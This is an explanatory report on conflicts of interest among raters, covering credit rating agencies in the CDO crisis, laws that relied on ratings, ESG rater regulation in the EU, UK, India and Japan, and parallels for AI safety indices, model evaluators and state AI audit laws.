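An analyst can legitimately adjust a model's result to account for something the model leaves out, such as the quality of a CDO's managers or the insurance on the deal. But neither of these explained the adjustments, and CDOs with larger adjustments later suffered worse downgrades. *Did Credit Rating Agencies Make Unbiased Assumptions on CDOs?* (Griffin and Tang, 2011) compares two departments within a single agency. The one that rated new deals used more favourable assumptions than the one that monitored existing deals, which had different financial incentives.

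Griffin, Nickerson and Tang (2013), in *Rating Shopping or Catering?*, tried to determine whether banks had merely shopped for favourable ratings or agencies had also relaxed their standards. If banks had merely shopped, a tranche rated AAA by both Moody's and S&P should have been safer than a tranche rated AAA by only one. The tranches with two AAAs defaulted more often, although investors had accepted lower interest on them. For the 716 CDOs where the researchers could see both agencies' assumptions, the estimated probabilities of default differed by 30.3% on average. The grades still matched because the stricter agency adjusted its result towards the other's. When Moody's assumptions allowed 10% more AAA debt than S&P's, S&P adjusted its result upwards by about 7%. In the reverse case, Moody's adjusted its result by about 3.5%.

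Earlier evidence pointed the other way. A draft of *The Credit Rating Crisis* found that tranches with a single rating were more likely to be downgraded by January 2008, as simple ratings shopping would predict. Many downgrades came after that date, so the later result deserves more weight.

In the published version of their paper, Benmelech and Dlugosz (2009) count 36,346 tranches that Moody's downgraded in 2007 and 2008, nearly a third of which had been rated AAA. According to the Senate Homeland Security Committee, the three largest agencies' annual revenue rose from less than $3 billion in 2002 to more than $6 billion in 2007, mostly from rating complex products.

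### What S&P and Moody's acknowledged

In February 2015 S&P agreed to pay $1.375 billion to settle lawsuits by the Justice Department, 19 states and the District of Columbia. As part of the settlement, S&P accepted the Justice Department's *Statement of Facts*, which is better evidence of motive than any correlation. According to the statement, S&P was preparing a new version of its CDO model in July 2005 when feedback from an investment bank suggested that S&P would lose business because of the update. A manager then reported that S&P had "toned down and slowed down" the release.

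In February 2007 the S&P staff who monitored mortgage securities recommended a public warning on tranches from about 30 deals. A committee that included people from the side of the business that rated new deals approved warnings for tranches from only 11. S&P kept rating new CDOs until July without allowing for the downgrades its analysts expected.

Moody's settled for nearly $864 million in January 2017. The Justice Department said Moody's had acknowledged using a more lenient standard than its published one for some Aaa CDO securities from 2004. Many of the banks arranging the deals knew this, but Moody's did not tell the general market.

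Neither settlement was a legal finding of guilt. PBS reported that S&P did not have to admit wrongdoing, and Moody's (2017) stressed that its agreement contained "no finding of any violation of law". S&P had earlier blamed the speed and extent of the housing downturn, which it said many others had also failed to foresee, according to HousingWire's *Credit ratings agencies a 'key cause' of the financial crisis*. The downturn explains some of the losses, but not why S&P delayed a model update after hearing from a customer.

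### Ordinary corporate debt

The agencies maintained that their errors were confined to complex products. *Who Prices Credit Rating Inflation?* (Herpfer and Maturana, 2025) tested this on simple company loans whose interest rate rises automatically when the borrower's credit rating falls. Under a $2.25 billion loan that Disney took out in 2005, a downgrade from A+ to A would have cost the company nothing, but a downgrade from A to A- would have cost it up to $225,000 a year. The researchers could therefore compare how an agency treated the same borrower when a downgrade was cheap and when it was expensive.

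A one-standard-deviation increase in the cost of a downgrade reduced the chance of one in a given quarter by 0.67 percentage points, about 25% of the usual rate. The effect was stronger when the agency's own grade determined the interest rate and when the client was potentially more profitable. It also held when commodity prices crashed, bad news that the affected borrowers could hardly hide. The agencies' behavior changed little from 2001 to 2016, and the settlements made no visible difference.

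The least informed investors probably lost the most from these delayed downgrades. Herpfer and Maturana found that the banks making the loans charged an interest margin about 6% higher for a one-standard-deviation increase in the conflict. The banks were also more likely to sell such loans, and the funds that bought them did not demand the same compensation.

Politicians often propose more competition as a remedy. Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, studied the growth of Fitch, whose share of corporate bond ratings in the median industry rose from less than a tenth in 1997 to about a third in 2007. Fitch grew faster in some industries than in others, so they could compare S&P's and Moody's grades under strong and weak competition. Where Fitch had a larger share, its rivals' grades were higher and less informative. Companies that S&P rated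 below investment grade were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as those it rated investment grade when competition was weak, but only 2.2 times as likely when it was strong.

Becker and Milbourn suggest that raters protect their reputations because they expect to profit from them later, and that competition shrinks those profits. But Bae, Kang and Wang (2015), in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, used a different adjustment for unobserved differences between industries and found no relation between Fitch's market share and the level of ratings. It is therefore disputed whether competition harms corporate bond ratings. Neither study gives much reason to hope that competition improves ratings when borrowers choose the rater.

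### The case for letting borrowers pay

Because issuers pay for ratings, the public can see them for free. A small saver can look up the same grade as a pension fund, and academics can check millions of grades against defaults. If subscribers paid instead, everyone else would have to do without ratings or rely on leaks, which would again undermine the raters' income.

Investors who pay for ratings also have conflicts of interest. A fund that owns a bond loses money when a rater downgrades it, and a fund that may hold only investment-grade debt may welcome a generous grade on a bond with a high yield. *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) describes an experiment in which the client's position biased participants' ratings under an investor-pays model. The bias was weaker when the company had more sophisticated investors, who might notice it.

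Investor-paid ratings are not always more accurate. Klement reports a comparison by Qin and Zhou (2023) in which S&P, which borrowers pay, warned of more defaults with fewer false alarms than Egan-Jones, which investors pay. Egan-Jones sometimes did better than Fitch, which borrowers also pay. S&P is far larger than Egan-Jones, so differences in staff and data may matter more than who pays.

*Getting Rid of Issuer Pay Will Not Improve Credit Ratings* (Lucas, 2023) argues that decades of easy fees left S&P without the skill to judge credit. Banks issued $509 billion of subprime mortgage bonds in 2006 and almost none after 2007, so S&P could no longer win new subprime fees by keeping old grades high, but it kept them high anyway. In July 2008, analysts at the bank UBS, where Lucas worked, named 257 bonds that they expected to lose everything, and all 257 eventually did. At the time, S&P still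 rated 39 of them investment grade. Lucas would require agencies to earn part of their income by selling credit research to investors, who would not buy bad analysis.

His evidence rules out one motive, the hope of new subprime fees. S&P still had others: the same banks bought ratings on other kinds of debt, and a mass downgrade would have meant admitting that its earlier ratings were wrong while it faced the threat of lawsuits. *Who Should Pay for Credit Ratings and How?* (Kashyap and Kovrijnykh, 2013) uses a mathematical model to show that raters can be slow to correct mistakes even under the best possible fee scheme. The fees that best reward an accurate first rating pay little after an error, so the rater has little reason to work on correcting it.

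In the same model, nobody else can observe how much effort a rater puts into investigating a borrower. The rater makes less effort and more errors when the borrower orders the rating than when investors do. But investors also order ratings that are not worth their cost, so either system may be better for society. The model leaves out ratings shopping, the main criticism of the issuer-pays system.

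The damage from the payer's influence seems to depend on the market. In ordinary corporate debt, it shifted ratings by a fifth of a category or somewhat delayed a downgrade. In mortgage securities it was disastrous, because a few large banks brought the agencies much of their business and could redesign the securities, which had little history to check a rating against.

### How ESG raters earn their money

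ESG raters usually describe themselves as subscriber-paid, but most of the large ones have several sources of income.

| Income | Who pays | Examples | What the payer may want |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subscriptions to ratings and data | Fund managers | MSCI, Sustainalytics | Useful grades that don't disqualify shares they already own |
| Index licences | Companies that run index funds | MSCI, S&P Global | Indices that attract savers and roughly track the market |
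| Advice on governance and sustainability | Companies under review | ISS, through a subsidiary | A better score |
| Fees for taking part | Companies under review | CDP, EcoVadis | A good score, or a customer's approval |
| Opinions on green bonds | Borrowers | Sustainalytics, S&P Global | A favourable opinion |

Index licences matter most at MSCI. It earned about $2.9 billion in 2024, more than half of it from indices and a little over a tenth from sustainability and climate products. Some of its licence fees rise with the amount of money in the funds that follow an index. MSCI therefore gains when ESG funds that follow its indices grow, and a rating method that excluded most of the popular large companies would make those funds harder to sell. The incentive alone doesn't show that MSCI has acted on it.

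Better evidence comes from two takeovers. In 2019 Moody's bought a majority of Vigeo Eiris, a French ESG rater, and S&P Global agreed to buy RobecoSAM's rating business, which ran the sustainability questionnaire S&P still uses. Companies that already paid Moody's or S&P for credit ratings became clients of the ESG rater's new owner. Li, Lou and Zhang, in *Do Commercial Ties Influence ESG Ratings?*, found that the ESG raters then gave these clients higher scores, especially those that did the most business with the new owner. The higher scores were also less informative about later ESG news. Because the takeovers were not a response to any single company's conduct, the results are hard to explain just by good companies buying more ratings.

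A rater's owners can matter too. Tang, Yan and Yao found in *The Determinants of ESG Ratings* that raters gave higher scores to "sister" companies, which share a major shareholder with the rater. The link is harder to interpret because the biggest fund managers own shares in almost every large company, and large companies tend to score well for other reasons. The EU's new law on ESG raters deals with some of these conflicts, but a letter grade alone still doesn't show readers who owns the rater or what else it sells.

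### Who pays the AI raters?

Developers don't pay the Future of Life Institute for a grade and can't refuse one, so they can't shop for a rating before publication. Afterwards, they can do something similar for free by advertising whichever scorecard ranks them highest. DeepSeek, for example, could truthfully quote its place in the middle of Stanford's Transparency Index and leave out its F from the Institute.

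Donors fund the Institute. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, made by far the largest gift, cryptocurrency worth about $665 million in 2021. Elon Musk gave $10 million for research grants in 2015, eight years before he founded xAI. SaferAI is much smaller and, like Ranking Digital Rights, has depended on grants.

Donors to these groups usually worry about AI already, and alarming grades support their case. A donor-funded rater may therefore grade too harshly, whereas an issuer-paid rater grades too generously. If the Institute were equally harsh on everyone, its letter grades would be too low but its ranking would be right.

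A link to one company could distort the ranking. Jaan Tallinn, who co-founded Skype and the Future of Life Institute, led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021, and Anthropic came first in the Index. In Tang, Yan and Yao's terms, that makes Anthropic something like a sister company. There is no sign that the link affected the grades. xAI got an F even though its founder once donated to the Institute, which suggests that the donation did not help it. Stanford's separate index also ranked Anthropic above OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI. The Institute says it chose its reviewers partly for their lack of conflicts of interest, and the reviewers, not the staff, decide the grades. But the staff choose the indicators, the evidence and the reviewers, so it would help if the Institute published its major donors' and board members' stakes in AI companies alongside the results.

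### Who pays the evaluators?

The closest AI equivalent to issuer-pays is that developers hire the outside organisations that test their new models for dangerous abilities, and this testing counts towards the developers' grades in the Index. When the Institute asked companies about their ties to these evaluators in its 2026 survey, they gave uneven answers.

OpenAI listed METR and two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, as having no financial ties to it and no material commercial dependency. It left three other testers, Apollo Research, Irregular and SecureBio, off both lists, though it said they had no governance ties. It also gives all its evaluators free use of its models, which it doesn't regard as a financial incentive. Google DeepMind said it pays its testers, checks their independence and never makes payment depend on their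 conclusions.

Meta listed Scale AI among its testers when asked for organisations without financial or governance ties, although it had bought 49% of Scale AI in 2025. The published answers contain no explanation from Meta or Anthropic of their evaluators' independence. Z.ai said it had commissioned no outside testing.

Payment by the developer is not a reason to reject a result. Evaluators need staff and computing power, and a developer that paid nobody might get no tests at all. But an evaluator that relies on a handful of customers is in much the same position as the agencies that rated CDOs for a few large banks, and outsiders have even less of a public record to check its work against.

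Developers also control what the public sees. Outside evaluators need OpenAI's approval to publish findings from tests before a model's release, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind have the final say over what appears in their own safety reports. OpenAI noted that METR, which published a report after such a review, said the changes did not affect its conclusions. Some evaluators, including government ones, prefer to keep their full findings private.

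Even if every evaluator were honest, these rules would let a developer shop for favorable results, for example by commissioning five tests and publishing the three most reassuring. The Institute could make this harder by asking each developer to name every evaluator it had approached and explain why it did not publish any missing findings.

Anyone asking who pays a rater should also ask about indirect payments. The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI, has promised to spend at least $1 billion in the year from March 2026, and its plans include support for independent testing. An evaluator with a grant from the Foundation could still accurately say that OpenAI had paid it nothing.

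## What happened when laws relied on private credit ratings?

Borrowers kept paying for credit ratings after Enron and after the mortgage crash partly because the law left them little choice. For decades, American regulators had written the agencies' ratings into their own rules, a practice called hard-wiring. A downgrade by Moody's could require a bank to raise more capital or sell a bond. No AI safety rating has that legal effect, but state laws have begun to give private AI auditors an official role.

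### How the grades got into the rules

The agencies had sold ratings for about twenty years before any regulator used them. In 1931 the Comptroller of the Currency, who supervises national banks, let banks keep highly rated bonds on their books at the price they had paid, but made them write down lower-rated ones. In 1936 the Comptroller barred banks from buying "speculative" securities, as defined by "recognized rating manuals". Mercatus Center's *A Brief History of Credit Rating Agencies* explains that these were the manuals of Moody's, Poor's, Standard and Fitch, and that banks could therefore buy only bonds rated BBB or better. Insurance regulators and then pension regulators adopted similar rules.

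In 1975 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) used ratings in its net capital rule, which makes a securities firm hold enough liquid assets to pay its customers if the firm fails. In counting its assets, a firm had to deduct 7% from the price of a bond with seven years left to run if two agencies rated it investment grade, and usually 15% if they did not. The SEC worried that a bogus agency might sell AAA grades to anyone, so it created a category of approved raters, the Nationally Recognized Statistical Rating Organizations (NRSROs), and put Moody's, S&P and Fitch in it. Other financial regulators adopted the same list.

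The SEC's list kept competitors out. According to the Mercatus Center, the SEC admitted only four more firms in the next 25 years, and mergers had brought the number back to three by the end of 2000. The SEC published no criteria and did not explain its refusals. A newcomer could hardly become nationally recognised, because borrowers had no legal use for its ratings until it was on the list. In 2006 Congress wrote criteria into law and told the SEC to stop keeping newcomers out, and within a few years there were ten NRSROs. The original three still account for more than 90% of outstanding ratings.

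The Basel Committee, where bank supervisors from the main economies agree on capital standards, spread the practice abroad in 2004. Under its standard method, a loan to a company rated AA- or better counted at 20% of its value when a bank calculated how much capital it needed, and a loan to a company rated below BB- counted at 150%. A loan to an unrated company counted at 100%, so a company weak enough to be rated below BB- was better off with no rating.

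### What one downgrade cost a bank

A bank's capital is the owners' money that absorbs its losses. American banks generally needed capital worth 8% of their assets, with each asset's value first multiplied by a risk weight. A 2001 federal rule based the weight for a mortgage security on its credit rating. The table shows the result for a bank that owned a $100 million tranche.

| Rating of the tranche | Risk weight | Capital required |
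|---|---|---|
| AAA or AA | 20% | $1.6 million |
| A | 50% | $4 million |
| BBB | 100% | $8 million |
| BB | 200% | $16 million |

A downgrade from AA- to A+, a single step on the agencies' scale, multiplied the capital requirement by two and a half. A fall from AAA to BB multiplied it by ten, even if the borrowers had not missed a payment. The rule also rewarded banks for buying the securities. With $8 million of capital, a bank could hold $200 million of ordinary mortgages, which carried a 4% requirement, or $500 million of AA tranches made from similar loans.

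A bank without spare capital had to raise more capital or sell its holdings, and other owners of the same tranche had to do so at the same time. In 1989 the ban on low-rated bonds began to apply to savings institutions, which had to sell large holdings. The Mercatus Center blames those sales for a major slump in the junk-bond market. The economists Andrew Ellul, Chotibhak Jotikasthira and Christian Lundblad later studied insurers, whose capital rules also depended on ratings, and found that those short of capital were more likely to sell bonds that had just lost investment grade. Prices of the bonds under the most selling pressure dropped and then recovered, which suggests that the rules caused part of the fall.

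The fixed steps also affected what investors bought. Bo Becker and Victoria Ivashina found that, among bonds with the same capital requirement, insurers tended to choose those with the highest yields, and so usually the highest risk.

### Information or a legal privilege?

Issuers will pay for a rating that gives them access to a market even if it gives investors no new information. Partnoy (2017), in *What's (Still) Wrong with Credit Ratings?*, calls such a rating a regulatory licence, an argument he first made in 1999. Most scholars then believed that the agencies depended on their reputations and would lose customers if they misled investors. Partnoy pointed out that the business had been small and not very profitable before regulators relied on it. He argues that as the rules multiplied from the mid-1970s, the agencies became more profitable and their ratings less informative. His theory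 explains why the three main agencies kept their customers despite their poor record on mortgage securities.

The best test came in 2003, when the SEC gave NRSRO status to Dominion, a Canadian firm that already rated many American borrowers. Darren Kisgen and Philip Strahan found that if Dominion rated a company higher than its rivals did, the company's borrowing costs then fell by about 0.39 percentage points for each step of difference. Investors could already see Dominion's ratings before 2003, so the most plausible explanation is that those ratings now counted in law.

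The Dominion result shows that the licence has value, but it does not rule out that the information in ratings is valuable too. Investors bought Moody's manuals before any rule required it, and low-rated companies default far more often than high-rated ones. Claire Hill, a law professor, disputed Partnoy's theory in 2004 and argued that the agencies did a good job of informing investors. Her account fits ratings of ordinary companies, which carried useful information as well as legal privileges. Partnoy's fits mortgage securities, where a bank had a reason to buy an AAA tranche even if it doubted the grade, because the rating reduced the capital it had to hold.

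Regulators also had a reasonable defence, because they needed some measure of risk. The first Basel agreement, in 1988, gave nearly all company loans the same weight, so a bank needed as much capital for a loan to a sound company as for a higher-interest loan to a failing one. Banks want low capital requirements, which gives them a reason to underestimate their own risk. Market prices plunge in a panic, and many bonds rarely trade. Officials could grade bonds themselves, but they would need a large staff and would face lobbying whenever a powerful industry got a poor grade. Ratings were public, cheap to use and backed by decades of default records. John Hunt, another law professor, gave the agencies "one cheer" in 2009 and used the dispute over valuing assets at market prices to defend rules based on ratings.

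The Mercatus Center proposed instead that each bank choose its own sources of information and justify the safety of its bonds to its supervisor.

### Taking the ratings out

In Section 939A of the 2010 Dodd-Frank Act, Congress gave every federal agency one year to review its rules for reliance on credit ratings. Each agency then had to remove references to ratings and substitute whatever standard of creditworthiness it thought appropriate. The replacements differed from rule to rule.

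| Rule | What replaced the rating |
|---|---|
| Which bonds a national bank may buy | The bank's own finding that the issuer can meet its commitments and is unlikely to default |
| Bank capital for mortgage securities | A formula based on the quality of the loans and the tranche's place in the queue for losses |
| Securities firms' net capital | The firm's own finding, under written procedures, that the credit risk is minimal |
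| Money market funds | The fund's own finding that the credit risk is minimal |

The new standards have weaknesses that ratings were supposed to fix. Several let a firm judge its own investments, subject to a supervisor's review. The American capital rules of 2013 gave nearly all company loans the same risk weight, as the 1988 Basel agreement had done.

Insurance fell outside section 939A because the states regulate it. Their joint body, the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, had already replaced ratings on mortgage securities in 2009 and 2010 with loss estimates from two private investment firms, PIMCO and BlackRock. It kept ratings for most corporate bonds. Becker, Marcus Opp and Farzad Saidi found that after the change insurers were much more likely to keep mortgage securities that had been downgraded, which reduced forced selling. But Becker and Opp had earlier calculated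 that by 2012 insurers needed only about a fifth of the capital that the old system would have required for these securities, which left a smaller safety margin.

### Whether reliance fell

Removing the references to ratings took far longer than a year. The SEC finished rewriting its money market rule in 2015 and was still deleting such references from a rule on securities trading in 2023. Section 939A did not abolish the NRSRO category or change state law, foreign rules or private contracts, and banks could still consult ratings as one source among several. Partnoy concluded in 2017 that regulated institutions still followed ratings mechanically and that some regulations still mentioned them.

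Investors whom the rules did not cover also kept using ratings. Ramin Baghai, Becker and Stefan Pitschner found that the mandates that tell bond managers what they may buy did not use ratings any less after the crisis. This counts against the strongest version of Partnoy's theory, since a manager who only wanted a legal privilege would have less reason to use ratings once the privilege shrank. But it fits his claim that reliance is hard to undo. A pension trustee who has always written "BBB or better" into a contract needs a simple replacement, and section 939A did not supply one.

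In March 2020, as the pandemic froze the bond market, even the Federal Reserve went back to using NRSRO ratings, this time to decide which companies' bonds it would offer to buy. A company that had been investment grade on 22 March stayed eligible if its rating later fell no lower than BB-. This rule was better designed than the old ones because the agencies could downgrade a company that far without cutting it off from help.

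Dodd-Frank's attempt to hold the agencies accountable for their mistakes went worse. It removed their exemption from liability for ratings that appear in the official documents for a bond sale. In July 2010 the agencies responded by refusing to let issuers include their ratings. Sales of asset-backed bonds stalled, but only because SEC rules required ratings in the documents for many of them. The SEC then told Ford's finance arm that it could leave the ratings out, and later extended the permission indefinitely. Partnoy calls this an end run around the law.

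Dimitar Dimitrov, Darius Palia and Leo Tang studied corporate ratings after the Dodd-Frank Act and found that the agencies gave lower grades and more false warnings. The harsher grades were no more informative, and prices reacted less to downgrades. The researchers concluded that the agencies were protecting themselves from penalties.

Legislators can use private grades and avoid much of this trouble. The law can set public criteria that any competent rater may meet, and withdraw approval from raters that fail them. It can provide another way to comply if raters withdraw or refuse to cooperate. It can delay the consequences of a lower grade, or spread them over several small steps, so that a rater can lower a grade without setting off a crisis. Giving the law an expiry date would also help, because the 1936 rule lasted more than seventy years.

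### Private audits in the AI laws

Four recent state laws deal with frontier AI developers or the people who audit them. The first, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), covers companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. They must publish a safety framework, comply with it and describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. When they release a model, they must also report how far outside evaluators were involved, though they can meet this requirement by truthfully reporting that none were.

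New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the final version dropped the third-party audit that earlier drafts included. The law firm Wiley notes in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) that a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can make rules under the Act.

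Illinois went further in July 2026 and became the first state to require outside audits (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). From 2028, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor gets access to unredacted documents and reports whether the company has substantially complied with the Act, which includes following its own framework. The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days.

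Under the Act, a company that skips the audit faces a fine of up to $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat violation. A bad report brings no automatic penalty, but the state's Attorney General could use it as evidence that the company had broken its own framework, which carries the same fines. A good report does not protect the company from prosecution. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, notes that auditors check each company against its own standards, so a company with an undemanding framework could pass more easily than one with a strict framework.

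Illinois also copied the issuer-pays model, with some safeguards. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The fee rule would not have fixed credit ratings, because the pressure on agencies came mainly from their fear of losing the next deal. The Act sets no limit on how often a developer may change auditors, so a company could replace a strict one each year. It also has no list of approved auditors, so newcomers can enter the market, but the developer is the first to judge whether an auditor is competent.

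California has chosen to approve AI auditors without requiring anyone to hire them. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 on 9 September 2026, together with a bill that CIO Dive describes as creating a state registry of AI auditors. The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires a state agency to set criteria by 2028 for "independent verification organizations", which are auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. These resemble NRSROs, but the agency must publish its criteria and set out grounds for withdrawing the status, such as conflicts of interest or misleading reports, while the 1975 system had no published criteria or stated grounds for withdrawal. The working groups that advise on the criteria must include engineers from competing AI companies as well as safety experts, so the companies under review will help shape the criteria for their own auditors.

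SB 813 also gives an audit some weight in court. If someone sues a developer over harm from an AI system, the fact that an auditor performed an audit under one of the identified standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. The clause does not specify how much the audit's findings should count. An earlier version was much closer to a regulatory licence. According to the successive drafts in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), a court would have presumed that a developer had taken reasonable care if a state-approved private body had certified its model, and the injured person would have had to prove otherwise. Developers would have wanted the certificate for its legal protection, whatever it revealed about the model, and would have had a strong reason to choose the most lenient certifier.

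None of the four laws makes permission to release a model depend on a private assessor's judgment, and none mentions the AI Safety Index or SaferAI's ratings. But pressure for stronger rules is growing. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) quotes a June 2026 essay in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory testing of the most powerful models by "a qualified third party" and for government power to block the release of unsafe ones. If a private tester's result decided whether a model could be released, the tester would have more power over developers than Moody's had over borrowers, who could still sell low-rated bonds at a higher interest rate. Amodei drew a comparison with the Federal Aviation Administration, a public body. Such a body could use private tests as evidence and make the decision itself.

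The category of verification organisation could also spread, as the NRSRO category did when other regulators borrowed it from the net capital rule. An insurer might require a report from an approved organisation before covering a developer, or a government department might require one before buying a model. Each new use would make approval more valuable to the organisations that already had it.

The AI Safety Index would be a poor basis for such laws, because its reviewers' judgements are too coarse for a sharp legal cutoff. Suppose a government bought AI models only from developers with a C (2.0) or better. Google DeepMind scored 2.01 in the Summer 2026 edition. If its average in one of the six domains had been a third of a letter grade lower, its overall score would have fallen by 0.05 and it would not have qualified.

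## How do governments regulate ESG raters?

After the 2008 financial crisis, the US Congress told regulators to stop relying on credit ratings. Few laws had relied on ESG ratings, and until recently hardly any regulators supervised the firms that sold them. In November 2021 IOSCO, the international association of securities regulators, recommended ways to supervise these firms. Japan, India, the EU and the UK have since acted.

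### What IOSCO asked for

IOSCO cannot bind anyone, so its ten recommendations list steps that people "could consider". The first is for regulators to pay more attention to ESG raters. According to Kenway's *IOSCO firms up proposals for tighter controls of ESG ratings*, regulators should also consider encouraging the industry to write voluntary common standards.

Most of the other recommendations are for raters, who should follow written procedures, use public data where possible, explain their methods, manage and disclose conflicts of interest, and protect confidential information. Manifest's *IOSCO calls for oversight of data providers* (2021) also mentions a request for better communication with rated companies "without undermining impartiality". IOSCO recommends that investors find out how the scores they buy are produced, and that companies make their sustainability reporting easier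 to use. It left raters to decide what to measure and how much weight to give each subject, and the governments that followed its advice have mostly done the same.

### The EU's licence

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/3005* (2024) has applied since 2 July 2026. It requires professional ESG raters to hold a licence from the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which already supervises credit rating agencies. The law defines an ESG rating as an opinion or score, using an established method and defined rating categories, on a company's environmental, social, human rights or governance record, or on its risks or impact in those areas. This definition applies whatever the firm calls its grades.

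A rater based in the EU needs a licence even if it only publishes its ratings on a website. A rater based elsewhere needs approval only if it supplies ratings by subscription or other contract to financial firms, companies or public bodies in the EU. It can get approval in three ways. The European Commission can accept its home country's rules as equivalent, a licensed sister company in the EU can take responsibility for its ratings, or ESMA can recognise it directly if it is small.

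**Other business.** A licensed rater may not sell consulting, credit ratings or audits. It may offer banking, insurance or investment services if it keeps them separate from its rating work, and it may run stock indices if ESMA approves its safeguards. These limits apply only to the legal entity that issues the ratings, so another company in the same group can still do the banned work. MSCI already produces its ratings in a separate subsidiary. Conflicts of interest can still arise between companies in a group. After Moody's and S&P Global bought ESG raters, those raters favoured their new owners' clients. ESMA can act on individual conflicts and, if other measures fail, order a rater to end the relationship that causes the conflict or to stop issuing ratings.

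**Disclosure.** Each rater must disclose who owns it, how it earns money, and an overview of its methods and data sources. It must state whether a rating assesses risks to the company, the company's impact or both, and in what proportion. It must also state whether the grade is absolute or relative to other companies. MSCI can still leave carbon out of a restaurant chain's rating, but it has to tell savers that the rating concerns financial risk. A rater that combines environmental, social and governance scores into one must publish the three weights.

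Some of the most useful details go only to customers and rated companies. These include how the rater uses industry averages to fill gaps and how it revises old data. A researcher would still need a subscription to check whether a rater had rewritten its past scores.

**Corrections.** A rater must notify a company at least two full working days before rating it for the first time and, on request, give it the underlying data free of charge. A drinks company could point out a wrong figure for its water use, but it could not demand a lower weight for water. The rater need not give notice of later updates, although the company can complain about them. For ratings that predate the law, ESMA (2025) expects raters to offer one such check when they next update the rating. Outsiders, such as villagers whose wells ran dry, have a weaker right. They can send the rater a "reasoned concern", and the rater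 must try to reply within 30 working days.

A small EU rater can register with ESMA instead of applying for a licence, and then follow only some of the rules for up to three years. A firm counts as small if it meets at least two of the three limits in ESMA's *ESG Rating Providers*, which are €5 million in assets, €10 million in turnover and 50 employees. Registered firms must disclose their methods, but they don't have to give rated companies two days' notice or give up other business. The German firm Creditreform Rating, one of the first to register, also issues credit ratings.

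ESMA can demand documents, inspect offices without warning, suspend a rater and fine it up to 10% of its annual turnover. If the rater belongs to a group, the limit usually depends on the whole group's turnover. Based on MSCI's 2024 revenue, its maximum fine would be about $290 million, most of what it earns in a year from its sustainability and climate products.

### The first five months

Medium-sized and large raters already operating in the EU had until 2 August 2026 to notify ESMA that they wanted to continue, and until 2 November to apply for a licence. Small raters had until 2 November to notify ESMA. Morningstar Sustainalytics (2026) announced in July that it had notified ESMA and would apply. A rater that has notified ESMA and applied on time can continue until ESMA decides. ESMA has 25 working days to check that an application is complete and then at least 90 to decide, so decisions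 on applications filed on the last day could come in April 2027 or later.

ESMA's *List of registered ESG providers* (2026), dated 13 August, contains 13 raters, all registered under the regime for small firms. Five are German, four Italian, two Austrian, one French and one Slovak. In 2022 ESMA had counted 59 raters active in the EU, including a few very large ones from outside it. The list does not yet include any of those large raters, which matter more to investors.

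According to Linklaters' *EU ESG Ratings Regulation resources*, the EU published the detailed standards on disclosure and separation of business on 28 July and applied them retroactively from 2 July. It is too early to tell whether the regulation has improved the ratings.

### The UK, India and Japan

The UK is two years behind the EU. Parliament approved the legislation in 2025, and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms, published its final rules on 3 November 2026. Professional Adviser's *FCA brings ESG ratings providers under scope for first time* (2026) reports that the FCA acted because global spending on ESG ratings and data had more than doubled between 2021 and 2025, yet users found it hard to understand how raters produced their scores, compare products or spot conflicts of interest. According to the FCA's *PS26/22*, raters can apply for authorisation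 from 24 June 2027 and will need it from 29 June 2028. BusinessGreen's *FCA sets out regulatory fees for ESG ratings providers* (2026) reported the fees for raters on 25 November.

The British approach relies more on the general rules for financial firms, including those that make senior managers personally accountable. The FCA's proposals expected raters to identify, prevent, manage and disclose conflicts of interest, whereas the EU bars raters from whole lines of business. Rated companies would be able to correct factual errors before and after publication, according to Foot Anstey's *FCA consultation for the regulation of ESG ratings*.

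India moved earlier and intervened more. Its securities regulator, SEBI, has required ESG raters to register since July 2023, under an amendment to its rules for credit rating agencies. A rater may charge investors or the companies it rates, but not both. SEBI also expects raters to consider issues that are particularly important in India, such as jobs in smaller towns, and to offer a "core" rating that uses only data an outside party has checked.

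Japan has a voluntary code of conduct for ESG raters instead of a licence. Its Financial Services Agency published the code in December 2022, with principles on quality, staff, independence, transparency, confidentiality and communication with companies. Raters that endorse the code must follow each principle or explain why they don't.

| Regime | Legal force | Start | Control over methods |
|---|---|---|---|
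| Japan | Voluntary code | December 2022 | Rater decides |
| India | Compulsory registration | July 2023 | Rater decides, but must consider Indian conditions and offer a rating from checked data |
| EU | Compulsory licence, or registration for small raters | July 2026 | Rater decides; authorities may not interfere |
| UK | Compulsory authorisation | June 2028 | Rater decides |

### Should regulators standardise the methods?

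EU law forbids ESMA, the Commission and national authorities from interfering with the content of ratings or raters' methods. A rater can therefore get a licence with a poor method if it applies the method consistently, can justify it and discloses it.

The case for this restraint is that investors want to know different things, and a common method would give them all the same answer. Azarmsa and Shapiro's model shows how specialised raters can be more informative when they disagree, and they conclude that governments should not try to reduce disagreement for its own sake. Rules that push raters towards the same subjects, methods or data would make their scores more correlated and could leave investors knowing less. An official method would also make the government partly responsible for every grade. Investors might treat a licensed rating as a public guarantee, as many did with AAA mortgage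 securities, and a mistake in the method would affect every rater at once.

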